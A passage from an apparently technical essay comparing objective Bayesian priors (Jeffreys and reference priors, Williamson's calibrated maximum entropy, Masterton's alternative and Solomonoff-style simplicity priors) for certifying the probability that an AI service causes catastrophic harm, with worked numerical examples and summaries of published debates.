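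However, none of the three probabilities in those simulations was below 10%, and the general result assumes a large sample. For a rare harm, a sample is large only if it contains a fair number of harms. In the running case, a failure-free record gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.019 harms per system-year. If the true rate were 0.02, 13.5% of services would have failure-free records and receive a bound below the true rate, so the bound's coverage would be about 86%. If the true rate were one in a million, the bound would almost always hold, but at 19,000 times the limit it would be too high to be useful for licensing.

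Statisticians disagree about how much coverage proves. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, a comment on Berger's article, argues that Bayesian procedures with good long-run properties are objective for that reason. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, replies to the same article that diffuse priors only sometimes help with calibration, and that all Bayesian work is subjective. Bernardo (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, finds coverage worth studying but puts invariance first and would not choose a prior by its coverage, partly because some standard non-Bayesian methods have coverage not worth copying. A regulator has more reason to side with Wasserman, since coverage is close to the calibration test and someone outside the dispute about priors can check it.

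### The prior depends on when testing was due to stop

Fisher information averages over data that the testers might have seen, so it depends on their plan. If they plan to run 1,000 tasks, the prior for θ is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Suppose they plan instead to continue until the first failure. The probability that it comes on task n is θ(1 − θ)^(n−1), and the average number of safe tasks before it is (1 − θ)/θ. The Fisher information is then

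I(θ) = 1/θ² + 1/[θ(1 − θ)] = 1/[θ²(1 − θ)],

and the Jeffreys prior is θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2).

Suppose that the first 1,000 tasks are all safe. The likelihood is (1 − θ)^1000 under both plans. With the fixed plan, the expected failure probability is 0.05%. With the open-ended plan, the posterior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^999.5, which has infinite total weight near zero, so it isn't a probability distribution. More safe tasks would not change this, and the assessor gets a usable posterior only once the system fails.

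Berger warns that ruling out values of θ below some tiny cutoff hides the problem without solving it. The posterior then depends on the cutoff, as it did for the 1/λ prior. The posterior probability that θ is at most one in a million is about 52% with a cutoff of 10⁻⁹ and about 69% with a cutoff of 10⁻¹².

Capping the test does produce a finite posterior, but that posterior depends on the cap. If the plan is to stop at the first failure or after a million tasks, whichever comes first, the expected failure probability after 1,000 safe tasks is about 0.012%, a quarter of the figure for the fixed plan with the same record. A developer could therefore improve an interim safety figure just by registering a longer test.

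Many Bayesians think that the testers' intentions should be irrelevant once the data are in, because of the *likelihood principle*, which says that only the likelihood of the actual data matters. Berger accepts that objective priors violate this principle. He sees the violation as a necessary consequence of objectivity, which he thinks makes sense only relative to a model. He also accepts that objective priors can allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but he considers a ban on such bets too strict when the aim is to communicate information. He says that violations of the likelihood principle tend to be extremely minor in practice, which is about right when there are plenty of failures. With 5 failures in 30 trials, the expected failure probability is 17.7% if the testers planned 30 trials and 16.4% if they planned to stop at the fifth failure. With no failures, whether the method gives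 any estimate can depend on the testers' plan.

The Jeffreys prior for a harm rate λ also depends on when observation stops. Observing a service for a fixed period gives λ^(−1/2), but waiting for its first harm gives 1/λ, which is also the prior Jaynes obtained from his two observers with different clocks. A deployed AI service fits neither plan well, because its operators would probably shut it down after a catastrophe and otherwise retire it on a date that nobody fixed in advance.

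### It also depends on which quantity is of interest

Jeffreys extended his rule to several parameters by replacing I(θ) with the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The extended rule is still invariant, but it performs poorly. Jeffreys himself abandoned it when dealing with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) write in *Overall Objective Priors* that they know of no multiparameter problem in which they would recommend it.

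One of their examples shows how bad the results can be. Engineers measure a large number of unknown quantities once each, with an error variance of 1. The Jeffreys prior is constant and gives sensible answers for each quantity separately, but not for the average of the squared quantities. Measurement error adds 1 to the average squared reading, and the posterior then adds another 1 for the remaining uncertainty. If the true average is 0.1, the posterior concentrates more and more tightly around 2.1 as the engineers measure more such quantities.

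Reference priors avoid this by treating one parameter as the parameter of interest. The assessor finds a reference prior for the other parameters with that one held fixed, averages them out of the model, and finds a reference prior for the parameter of interest in the simpler model. The result often works well for that parameter, but a different parameter of interest can require a different prior. In the bell-curve model, the mean and the standard deviation have the same reference prior, but their ratio has a different one.

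This is awkward for a certificate that reports several numbers. Suppose 1,000 tasks were all safe, and the assessor has listed 999 kinds of harm that might have occurred. The reference analysis for any one outcome gives it an expected probability of (x + 1/2)/(n + 1), where x is the number of times it occurred in n tasks. Each kind of harm gets about 0.05%, and the safe outcome gets 99.95%. The 1,000 figures add up to about 150%, even though each task has exactly one outcome.

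### The length of the list of harms

An assessor who wants figures that add up to 100% could go back to the Jeffreys prior for all the classes together, which in effect adds half an imaginary observation to every class. After 1,000 tasks, all of them safe, the probability of harm with only the two classes "safe" and "harmful" is 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%. With 999 harmful classes and one safe class, the imaginary observations of harm add up to 499.5, so the probability of harm is 499.5/1,500, or about 33%. Bringing that figure down to 0.05% would take almost a million safe tasks.

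Berger and colleagues found the same fault in a case with 1,000 classes and three observations, two in one class and one in another. The Jeffreys prior left those two classes with a combined probability of 0.8%, because the imaginary observations in the 998 empty classes outweighed the real ones.

Their first repair is to find a single prior whose conclusions about each class are, on average, as close as possible to those of the separate reference analyses. They consider only priors that add the same amount, a, to every class. For m classes, the best value of a is about 0.8/m, which they round to 1/m. The added amounts then total one imaginary observation, however many classes there are. In their three-observation case, the two observed classes get about 50% and 25%.

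The table applies both priors to the 1,000 safe tasks.

| Classes on the assessor's list | Jeffreys prior | Repaired prior, a = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 safe, 1 harmful | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 safe, 10 harmful | 0.50% | 0.09% |
| 1 safe, 100 harmful | 4.8% | 0.10% |
| 1 safe, 999 harmful | 33% | 0.10% |
| 999 safe, 1 harmful | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

The repair stops a long list of harms from inflating the probability of harm, but the last row shows that this probability drops to about one in a million if the assessor divides the safe outcomes finely and lumps the harms together. Under the repaired prior, harm gets a share of the single imaginary observation equal to its share of the classes. The result can therefore vary by a factor of a thousand depending on how the assessor draws up the list, which would give a developer an incentive to divide the safe outcomes finely.

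The second repair is a hierarchical model in which the assessor treats a as unknown, with its own reference prior, so that the data help determine how much weight the empty classes get. If the observations fall in only a few of many classes, the posterior favours small values of a. A simplified version fixes a at its most probable value, but this fails if all the observations fall in one class. The most probable value is then zero, which Berger and colleagues say cannot be used. A perfect safety record with a single safe class is such a case, and setting a to zero would give every kind of harm zero probability.

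The full version, which averages over *a*, still works. For 1,000 safe tasks and 999 unseen kinds of harm, it gives a harm probability of about 0.007%, roughly a fourteenth of what the first repair gives.

### The published comments

Four comments appeared with the 2015 paper, all titled *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*. Sivaganesan points out that the two repairs lead to different priors and asks how to choose between them. Datta and Liseo prefer the hierarchical one because it doesn't depend on a list of quantities that people happen to care about. But they call it "hopeless" to look for a good automatic prior when there are three observations and about 1,000 parameters, and they think some outside guidance is unavoidable.

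Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña raise a more basic objection. Both repairs require the statistician to pick a family of candidate priors, such as those that add the same amount to every class, and the paper gives no general rule for picking it. They argue that the model itself should determine the family if the method is to be objective. They describe the paper as "more of a brainstorming than a systematic treatment". Rousseau doubts that a single prior can suffice in models with infinitely many parameters, where a prior may work well overall and still lead to very poor answers to particular questions.

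In their *Rejoinder* (2015), Berger, Bernardo and Sun agree with most of this. They had worked on the problem for years before accepting that they could not find a general solution. They advise using a common reference prior if all the natural parameters share one, otherwise the hierarchical method if the problem has a suitable structure, and the distance-based repair if neither applies. They suspect that no prior is optimal for every question, and that the best anyone can find may be one that is reasonable for the questions people care about.

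Berger and colleagues say they have little or no theory to guide the choice of prior for complex models built from simpler parts. In their own work, they use a prior known to be good for a part, with no assurance that it is good within the whole. They also warn that standard objective priors can be terrible when a model sits at a higher level of a hierarchy. A world model that covers an AI system, its users and their surroundings would have many such parts and levels.

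## Williamson's calibrated objective Bayesianism

Maximum entropy and reference priors both supply a prior, which Bayes' rule then combines with the record. The philosopher Jon Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism has no separate prior. The assessor uses all the evidence to work out which *chances* of harm remain possible, and a rule then picks one probability from that range. A chance is a physical probability, a fact about the system and its surroundings, just as a coin's bias is a fact about the coin. Jaynes rejected such probabilities, but Williamson's theory depends on them.

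### Three norms in place of a prior

Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, sets three norms for rational degrees of belief:

- *Probability*: they obey the laws of probability.
- *Calibration*: they agree with the chances, as far as the evidence establishes what the chances are.
- *Equivocation*: they are otherwise spread as evenly as possible over the basic outcomes.

Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes and the assessor knows only that the first has a chance of 0.1. Calibration gives the first outcome a probability of 0.1, the laws of probability leave 0.9 for the other three, and equivocation divides that equally, so each gets 0.3.

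Let ℙ* be the set of chance distributions that the evidence leaves open. The assessor's distribution must lie in the *convex hull* of ℙ*, which contains the members of ℙ* and all their weighted averages. Under Equivocation, the assessor then adopts the distribution in the hull with the greatest entropy.

This procedure has no prior or posterior. Landes and Masterton (2016), in *Invariant Equivocation*, call the theory "entirely kinematic", meaning that the evidence an assessor has today determines today's beliefs, whatever the assessor believed yesterday. When new evidence arrives, the assessor works out the new range of chances and maximises entropy again from the beginning. Williamson reports that this gives the same answer as applying Bayes' rule to the perfectly even distribution when the evidence consists of definite statements, such as "the first trial was safe". The two methods can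 disagree when the evidence is about chances or averages, as with the three-sided die.

Williamson's theory can leave the assessor a choice of probabilities. His summary of it, *Objective Bayesianism*, rejects the common view that evidence uniquely determines a rational set of beliefs. Oliveira (2010), reviewing Williamson's book *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, quotes him as saying that probabilities are "not always fully determined" and that, when they are, the evidence alone doesn't determine them. One source of freedom is technical. If the evidence shows that a chance is strictly below one in a thousand, there is no largest permitted value, so the assessor has to choose one close enough to that limit. The probabilities also depend on the assessor's language, which supplies the basic outcomes.

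Assessors can also differ over the evidence, which Williamson takes to be whatever a person grants in a given role. In Oliveira's example, a parent might take a daughter's word for something that the same person would question as a juror. Similarly, a developer might grant that its test environment resembles the real world, while a regulator doesn't. Landes and Masterton report Williamson's answer that objectivity comes in degrees and that his theory has more of it than its rivals. That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher, but it means the theory passes the uniqueness test only after the assessors have agreed on the outcomes and on what to take for granted.

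### A harm chance between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³

Suppose the basic outcomes are "harm" and "no harm", and the evidence establishes only that the chance of catastrophic harm next year is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. With only two outcomes, entropy increases as the probability of harm rises towards one half. Within the permitted range, entropy is therefore greatest at 10⁻³, so the assessor must adopt that probability. The answer would be the same if the lower bound were zero.

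*How objective is objective Bayesianism*, Häggström's hostile review of Williamson's book, discusses a medical case of the same form. A physician knows only that between 10% and 40% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. Under Williamson's rule, the physician should believe to degree 0.4 that the patient is ill, a conclusion Häggström at first thought Williamson meant as a joke.

The rule moves the probability of harm towards an even division among the outcomes the assessor lists. With two outcomes, the even division is one half, so the rule selects the highest chance of harm that the evidence allows, which looks attractively cautious to a regulator. If the assessor instead lists one harmful outcome and 999,999 safe ones, an even division gives harm a probability of one in a million. That is inside the permitted range, so the rule selects it, and the reported probability falls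 by a factor of a thousand. Häggström uses the medical case to object to this dependence on the list of outcomes, and Williamson replies that a language which has evolved to describe the world is itself some evidence about the world.

Even with just two outcomes, the rule is cautious only about unlikely harms. If an attacker has already taken control of an AI system, and the evidence puts the chance of harm between 60% and 90%, the rule gives 60%, because that is the value nearest one half. It is also the most optimistic figure in the range.

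### Minimising the worst-case loss

Williamson's argument for equivocation is about avoiding losses. People act on their beliefs, but someone forming a belief may not know which decisions it will affect. Williamson therefore proposes a *default loss function*, which represents the losses to expect in the absence of information about any particular decision. It has to meet five conditions:

- There is no loss if the outcome that occurs had probability 1.
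- The loss grows as the probability given to that outcome falls.
- The probabilities given to the other outcomes make no difference.
- Losses on independent questions add up.
- The loss doesn't depend on which list of outcomes the event belongs to.

Probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The only function that meets all the conditions is −k log P, where P is the probability given to the outcome that occurs and k is a positive constant.

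Now let the assessor report a probability of harm q when the true chance is p. With k = 1, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The assessor doesn't know p, so Williamson considers the worst value of p that the evidence allows. For any q below one half, the expected loss increases with p, which makes p = 10⁻³ the worst case.

| Reported probability of harm | Expected loss if the chance is 10⁻⁹ | Expected loss if the chance is 10⁻³ |
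|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000002 | 0.0207 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0138 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0005 | 0.0081 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |

The answer with the greatest entropy, 10⁻³, also has the smallest figure in the last column. This follows from a general theorem. If the evidence confines the chances to a closed convex set and can be expressed without the words "all" and "some", then only the distribution with the greatest entropy minimises the worst-case expected loss. Williamson says it is an open question how far the theorem extends beyond such evidence. Landes and Williamson (2015), in *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages*, had already argued that this kind of reasoning can provide most of the motivation for maximum entropy.

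This caution is about inaccuracy. The logarithmic loss penalises an assessor for giving a low probability to what happened, by the same formula whether that was a catastrophe or a quiet year. None of the five conditions refers to how bad the harm is. Williamson notes that the argument can be recast in terms of inaccuracy, with no reference to practical losses.

In the two-outcome case with a rare harm, an assessor who is cautious about accuracy and one who is cautious about harm would choose the same probability, but in the attacker case they would choose different ones. Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100 units and shutting the system down a loss of 70. The assessor who is cautious about accuracy selects a probability of 60%, so the expected loss from leaving the system running is 60, and the assessor leaves it on. An assessor who is cautious about harm would use the highest probability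 the evidence allows, 90%, and shut the system down because the expected loss from leaving it running would be 90.

Williamson could answer that a probability has to serve many decisions, and that we consider the losses from each decision afterwards. But the theorem covers only the default loss, so it guarantees nothing about the worst-case loss from a particular decision. A regulator deciding on a licence knows roughly what the decision is and how much harm the errors would do, so it has less need of a default loss.

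### How a safety record becomes a constraint

Entropy maximisation alone doesn't allow someone to learn from a sample. A person who had seen 100 black ravens would still assign a probability of one half to the next raven being black. In his 2010 book, Williamson says that the evidence constrains this probability to be close to 1, and he leaves the details to statistics. Häggström objects that this treats the central problem of induction as a black box.

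The 2023 review specifies this step in more detail. The assessor takes a sample and finds the narrowest confidence interval within which they are prepared to infer that the chance lies. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method with coverage of at least 95%. The interval then constrains belief. If it runs from 0.7 to 0.8, the rule gives the next positive outcome a probability of 0.7.

Williamson sees an advantage in keeping the statistics separate from the logic. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built learning into the logic, which required treating the order of the trials as irrelevant. Williamson's assessor can drop that assumption when it is unsuitable, for example when the developer updated the AI system halfway through testing.

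In the running case of 100 failure-free system-years, still assuming independent harms at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is about 0.03. The rule selects the top of the range, so the probability of harm next year is about 3.0%. It would be 2.3% at a confidence level of 90% and 4.5% at 99%. The certified harm probability is therefore an ordinary confidence limit, and maximising entropy only determines which end of the range to report.

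The interval from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ is also harder to obtain than it looks. Establishing an upper limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take about 3,000 system-years. The assessor would then treat the limit as established, although the method can miss the true value up to 5% of the time, an error rate fifty times the probability being reported.

The two-hypothesis example shows what happens when a possibility is excluded from the range. The harm rate is 0.001 for a good design and 0.1 for a faulty one, and assessors A and B started with probabilities of 50% and 5% that the design was faulty. A third assessor applies Williamson's rule with harm and no harm as the only outcomes, and rules out the faulty design once it would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

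| Harm-free system-years | Assessor A | Assessor B | Williamson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.57% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.24% | 0.17% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For almost 30 years of clean record, the third assessor reports the same figure as if the design were certainly faulty. The figure then drops by a factor of about 95. At 30 years the third assessor would license the system under the 0.5% limit, while assessor A would still refuse. If the third assessor had required 99% confidence, the drop would have come after about 46 years.

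The confidence level is therefore an important choice, and the three norms don't determine it. Williamson (2019), in *Calibration for Epistemic Causality*, accepts that what people infer from their evidence may depend on their utilities, so someone who would suffer more from a false conclusion may infer more cautiously. He adds that what people infer also depends partly on what they are disposed to infer. A regulator could fix the level by convention, as it could fix a default prior, but someone's view of the stakes would then affect the certified number through the confidence level, even though the assessor never chose a prior.

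In *Bayesian philosophers vs Bayesian statisticians*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticised Williamson's separation of philosophical from statistical questions. Williamson replied there that he doesn't offer a general solution to the problem of statistical inference, and that his approach can help "at best" with certain specific problems.

The review also extends the rule to statements about an unending series of cases. The even distribution treats each case as a separate toss of a fair coin, so "no case ever causes harm", the claim a lifetime guarantee would need, has probability zero. No finite record of safe cases can raise it. The assessor can get a positive probability only by including one as a premise. If the premise is that "every case is safe" has probability 0.7, the first case is safe with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3.

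### Giving up conditionalization

Philosophers call updating by Bayes' rule *conditionalization*. Williamson accepts Friedman and Shimony's point that conditionalization conflicts with maximum entropy, but he keeps maximum entropy and gives up conditionalization. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, had considered conditionalization the essence of Bayesianism and was astonished to find a Bayesian who rejected it.

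Häggström also finds the move inconsistent. Williamson defends the probability norm with a *Dutch book* argument, which concerns bets that are certain to lose. In 1973 Paul Teller published a similar argument about bets placed before and after new evidence, in which anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditionalization is vulnerable to a sure loss. *Deconstructing Dynamic Dutch Books* (Williamson 2012) describes three responses: accept conditionalization, do without any universal updating rule, or deny that a sure loss over time matters much. Williamson takes the third and says he is in the minority.

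His reason is that the argument would also rule out conditionalization. Suppose it is generally known that you are about to receive evidence that won't count against some claim. Your degree of belief in it can then only rise or stay the same, and a bookmaker can profit from any rise, even if you conditionalize. Williamson's example is a juror waiting to hear a competent prosecutor.

Corey, a commenter on Williamson's post, replies convincingly that the averaging rule behind the three-sided die objection applies here too. If no possible later probability is lower than the present one, none can be higher either. The juror already expects a strong case, so a weak one should lower the probability of guilt. Häggström concludes that Williamson's bookmaker profits only by having evidence that the bettor lacks.

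An assessor who follows Williamson's own rule can lose money even to a dealer who has no extra information. Suppose a contract pays $1 million if an AI service causes harm in some later year, and the chance of harm is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. The rule uses the top of the range, so the assessor values the contract at $1,000. A study will soon show whether the chance is above or below 10⁻⁶. If it is above, the value stays at $1,000, and if it is below, the value drops to $1. The dealer can sell the contract to the assessor now and offer to buy it back after the study. The assessor can't gain from the two trades and may lose $999.

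Williamson also argues that conditionalization gives wrong answers. In one of his examples, an agent starts out 20% confident that Peterson is a Swede and 80% confident that he is a Norwegian, then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. Maximum entropy raises the probability that Peterson is a Swede to 80%, which Williamson thinks is right, whereas conditionalizing the agent's stated prior on the statistic gives 50%. Häggström answers that the statistic settles the probability only if someone picked Peterson at random from all Scandinavians. If it does settle the probability, the prior was already incoherent, because it treated the two nationalities as equally likely given that statistic.

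Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, give a later example that is harder to dismiss. An agent knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and believes to degree 0.3, on weaker evidence, that a patient called Fred will have a recurrence of cancer. The agent then learns that the two claims are either both true or both false. "Both true" started with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and "both false" with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so conditionalization lowers the probability of rain to 50%. Wallmann and Williamson think it should at least be permissible for the known chance to carry more weight than the belief about Fred. On Williamson's theory, the agent starts again with the new evidence and can keep the probability of rain at 70%.

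This example does illustrate that a single number like 0.3 doesn't show how weak its basis is. But Williamson's remedy leaves the assessor open to the contract trade, and a certifying body that used the remedy could often predict the direction of its revisions.

### Masterton's alternative: spread belief over the chances

In the contract example, a coherent assessor could value the contract at $1,000 only by being certain that the chance was exactly 10⁻³, the top of the range, because an average can't equal the largest possible value unless all the weight is there. Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, keeps calibration but has the assessor spread belief evenly over the hypotheses about the chance instead, then take the expected chance. For a range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, this gives the midpoint, about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

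Landes and Masterton compare the two methods using the example of a coin that came from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins whose chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, machine B between 0.54 and 0.72, and machine C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's rule gives heads a probability of one half, the same as it would if machine A were the only machine. Masterton's original rule gives about two thirds.

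Landes and Masterton then change the example so that there are fifty machines of type C and still one each of types A and B. The range of possible chances is the same, so neither answer changes, although the coin almost certainly came from a type C machine. They therefore propose spreading belief evenly over the machines first and then over the chances within each machine's range, which gives 75.25%. They concede that their method doesn't cover an assessor who can't divide the situation into definite scenarios, and someone assessing a new AI system may well be in that position.

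In the harm case, Masterton's answer is half of Williamson's, but its worst-case loss is barely higher (0.0081 against 0.0079 in the table of losses). Both answers depend almost entirely on the upper end of the range. Masterton spreads belief evenly over the chance itself, which puts 90% of the weight on chances above 10⁻⁴. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the chance would instead give an expected chance of about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

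Landes and Masterton score the comparison between the two rules as a 1:1 draw. Adding an unrelated statement to the language changes Masterton's answer but not Williamson's. Suppose the assessor adds "the operator was born on a weekday" and has no evidence about it. There are now four basic outcomes, and Masterton's even spread over all the permitted distributions gives harm an expected chance of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A second unrelated statement raises it to 8 × 10⁻⁴, and with many such statements it approaches Williamson's 10⁻³.

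Masterton's rule does better when the assessor adds statements about chances to their language. Landes and Masterton show that, given the same evidence, spreading belief over chances, over distributions of chances, or over any higher level always gives the same answer. Williamson's rule would change from its original answer to Masterton's once the language included hypotheses about chances.

Williamson has two reasons for leaving such hypotheses out of the language. Calculations become exponentially harder as the number of statements grows, so he argues that even an ideal agent should have no more statements than necessary. He also worries that an agent who forms beliefs about chances may then need beliefs about those beliefs, with no natural stopping point. Landes and Masterton's result largely resolves the second worry, since adding further levels of belief changes nothing. They recommend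 whichever method suits the circumstances, which they expect will usually be Masterton's.

### Evidence that leaves a gap

The calibration norm allows any weighted average of the chance distributions that the evidence leaves open. If an assessor knows that the chance is either x or y, any probability between them is permissible. Landes and Masterton explain why with the example of a claim that the evidence shows is already settled, so its chance is either 0 or 1. If averages weren't allowed, an assessor who had no idea which it was would have to be certain that the claim was true or certain that it was false.

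Averaging can produce a probability that the evidence rules out as the true chance. Suppose the evidence shows that the chance is either between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.8. Masterton's rule gives 0.47, which is in neither range. Landes and Masterton don't consider this a serious flaw and blame the poor state of the evidence. That seems right for an assessor who wants an expected chance, because an average of several possibilities need not be one of them.

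Wheeler (2012), in *Objective Bayesian calibration and the problem of non-convex evidence*, raises a harder case, in which the evidence is qualitative. Such evidence, for example that one event is irrelevant to another, constrains the assessor's beliefs directly rather than through chances. The distributions that satisfy such a constraint may not form a convex set, so an average of two of them can violate it.

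To illustrate the problem, suppose an AI system has two safeguards that fail independently under each of two permitted distributions. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under the other. The two distributions have equal entropy, and the mixture with the greatest entropy gives them equal weight. Under that mixture, each safeguard fails with probability 0.5, but both fail together with probability (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independence would require.

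If 0.1 and 0.9 are rival hypotheses about a shared chance, 0.41 is the sensible probability that both safeguards fail, because the failure of one is evidence that the other is unreliable too. But if the evidence is that neither failure should affect the assessor's belief about the other, the mixture contradicts that evidence. The assessor could exclude the averages and keep the irrelevance, but would then have no rule for choosing between two distributions with the same entropy, one giving a 1% probability that both safeguards fail and the other 81%.

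## Priors that favour short hypotheses, and the harm bounds built on them

Maximum entropy, reference priors and Williamson's rule all start from something the assessor has already specified, such as a list of outcomes or a statistical model with a few parameters. An assessor building a Bayesian world model for an advanced AI system has to compare whole theories of how the system affects the world, and there are infinitely many of these. They can't all get the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. The probabilities have to shrink towards zero, so the assessor needs a rule for deciding which theories get the small ones.

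The best-known rule favours theories with shorter descriptions. The assessor writes every theory as a computer program in one chosen language and gives it a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest program in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior.

### Solomonoff's coin flips

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff derived this kind of prior in 1964 by imagining a universal computer, one that can run any program, with coin flips supplying the program's bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines the prior probability of a string of data as the probability that the computer's output starts with that string. A particular L-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−L). If no program is the beginning of a longer one, a run of coin flips can match only one of them, so these probabilities add up to at most one. In effect, Solomonoff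 applied indifference to the bits of a program instead of to the theories. The guide connects the method with Occam's razor and with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data.

Bits also make a prior easy to compare with evidence, since one bit of length changes the odds as much as a likelihood ratio of two. In the two-hypothesis example, with harm rates of 0.001 for a good design and 0.1 for a faulty one, 20 harm-free system-years count about 2.9 bits against the faulty design. Assessors A and B started 4.2 bits apart, at 50% and 5%. In the running case, 100 failure-free system-years favour a service exactly at its limit over one a thousand times above it by only 0.14 bits, so one bit of description length would matter seven times as much as the whole record.

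### Why Bengio wants short theories

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a prior that favours short hypotheses for an AI that predicts harm. Bengio worries mainly about confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. When many explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training tends to settle on one, which may overlook a danger. If the hypotheses are programs of any size, Bengio is confident that they include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. The prior gives every program some weight before the data rule most of them out.

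*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the "Scientist AI" design, which grew from this idea, and uses the same prior. It calls the choice of language for the theories "an important question" but does not answer it.

Bengio's one suggestion about the language is that an AI could describe a known theory by citing it, which would usually make human theories shorter than new ones. Picking one paper out of a library of 100 million takes about 27 bits, whereas spelling out a new theory could take thousands. Bengio sees this as a safeguard, because the AI would at least consider every danger that people have already thought of and that the data allow. But the prior would then depend on what people happen to have published. A type of failure that nobody has described would start with a tiny weight, and new kinds of AI systems are likely to fail in such ways.

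Short theories aren't always cautious either. For example, "This system never causes harm" is about as short as a theory of a safety record can be.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

Defenders of the prior often answer worries about the language with the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Take two universal languages, U and V. Someone can write an interpreter in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program makes it a U program, so for every hypothesis H,

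L_U(H) ≤ L_V(H) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. The two lengths therefore never differ by more than the longer interpreter, however complicated H is.

The theorem puts no limit on c. A difference of c bits in length is a factor of 2^c in prior weight, or about a thousand for 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100. A one-kilobyte interpreter, at about 8,000 bits, would allow a factor of about 10²⁴⁰⁸. The theorem is useful to mathematicians who study strings whose length grows without limit, because a constant eventually becomes negligible by comparison, but an assessor has to report one number from a fixed amount of data.

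A difference of only a few bits in description length can change the result in the running case. Suppose the assessor considers only harm rates of 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³ and so on per system-year, and gives more weight to rates with shorter descriptions. The table compares three ways of writing the rate, with the weights scaled to add up to one.

| How the language states the rate | Prior probability that the service meets its limit | After 100 failure-free system-years |
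|---|---|---|
| In full, as in 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| The exponent, in tally marks | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| The exponent, as a binary number | 18.8% | 46% |

Writing 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 bits in the first language, 6 in the second and 5 in the third. All three languages are reasonable choices, yet the final probability differs by a factor of about 2,000 across them. The first behaves much like a prior that is constant in λ, while the third is closer to one that is constant in log λ, so choosing a notation raises the same problem as choosing a parameterization.

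### What the critics and defenders say

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts that simplicity depends on the language, since an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. It concludes that the prior reflects background knowledge and assumptions about which structures are natural. It also describes another Bayesian reason for preferring simple theories, based on the likelihood. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it may give little to the ones that occur. For example, a theory on which a task never fails gives 100 safe tasks a probability of 1, while a model that allows any failure probability, with a uniform prior, gives them 1/101. The simpler theory gains a factor of 101 even if both began with equal weight. This factor depends on the prior inside the flexible model, and with the Jeffreys prior it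 is about 18.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends Solomonoff's method but acknowledges that people have trouble agreeing on what makes a universal machine "natural". It argues that the choice of machine matters only for short data. If the string is short, someone can pick a machine that predicts any given finite continuation, but as the string grows, the prediction stops depending on the machine. Someone with short data can lengthen them by putting prior knowledge in front, up to the whole of science.

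This is a good reply for questions that the accumulated data bear on, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened. One theory might say that an AI service will go on as before, and another that it will do so until next March and then cause a catastrophe. Both fit the service's record and all other scientific data equally well, so until March their relative odds depend only on the choice of language.

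The mathematics supports the same worry. Solomonoff's mixture of theories always gives the data at least w times the probability that the true theory gives them, where w is the true theory's prior weight. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) attributes the method's reliability to this property, called *universal dominance*, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation. Dominance limits the total error over all time. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss relative to it is at most 1,000 bits, where the loss on each prediction is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. But giving a probability of one in a million to a catastrophe that was certain to happen adds only about 20 bits to the loss, so the limit would allow about fifty such mistakes.

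*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the defenders' two main replies to critics undermine each other. The first reply, to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine, is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. The second, to the objection that no computer can calculate the prior, is that computers can approximate it. But the computable approximations lack the universal convergence that the first reply depends on, because for any computable predictor someone can write a short program that always outputs whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor will never learn to predict it.

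A defender could assume that the world is not arranged to make a particular predictor fail. That seems reasonable, but the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions about the world unnecessary. Bengio's programme has to rely on approximations because it would use neural networks to estimate the posterior.

### A bound from cautious theories

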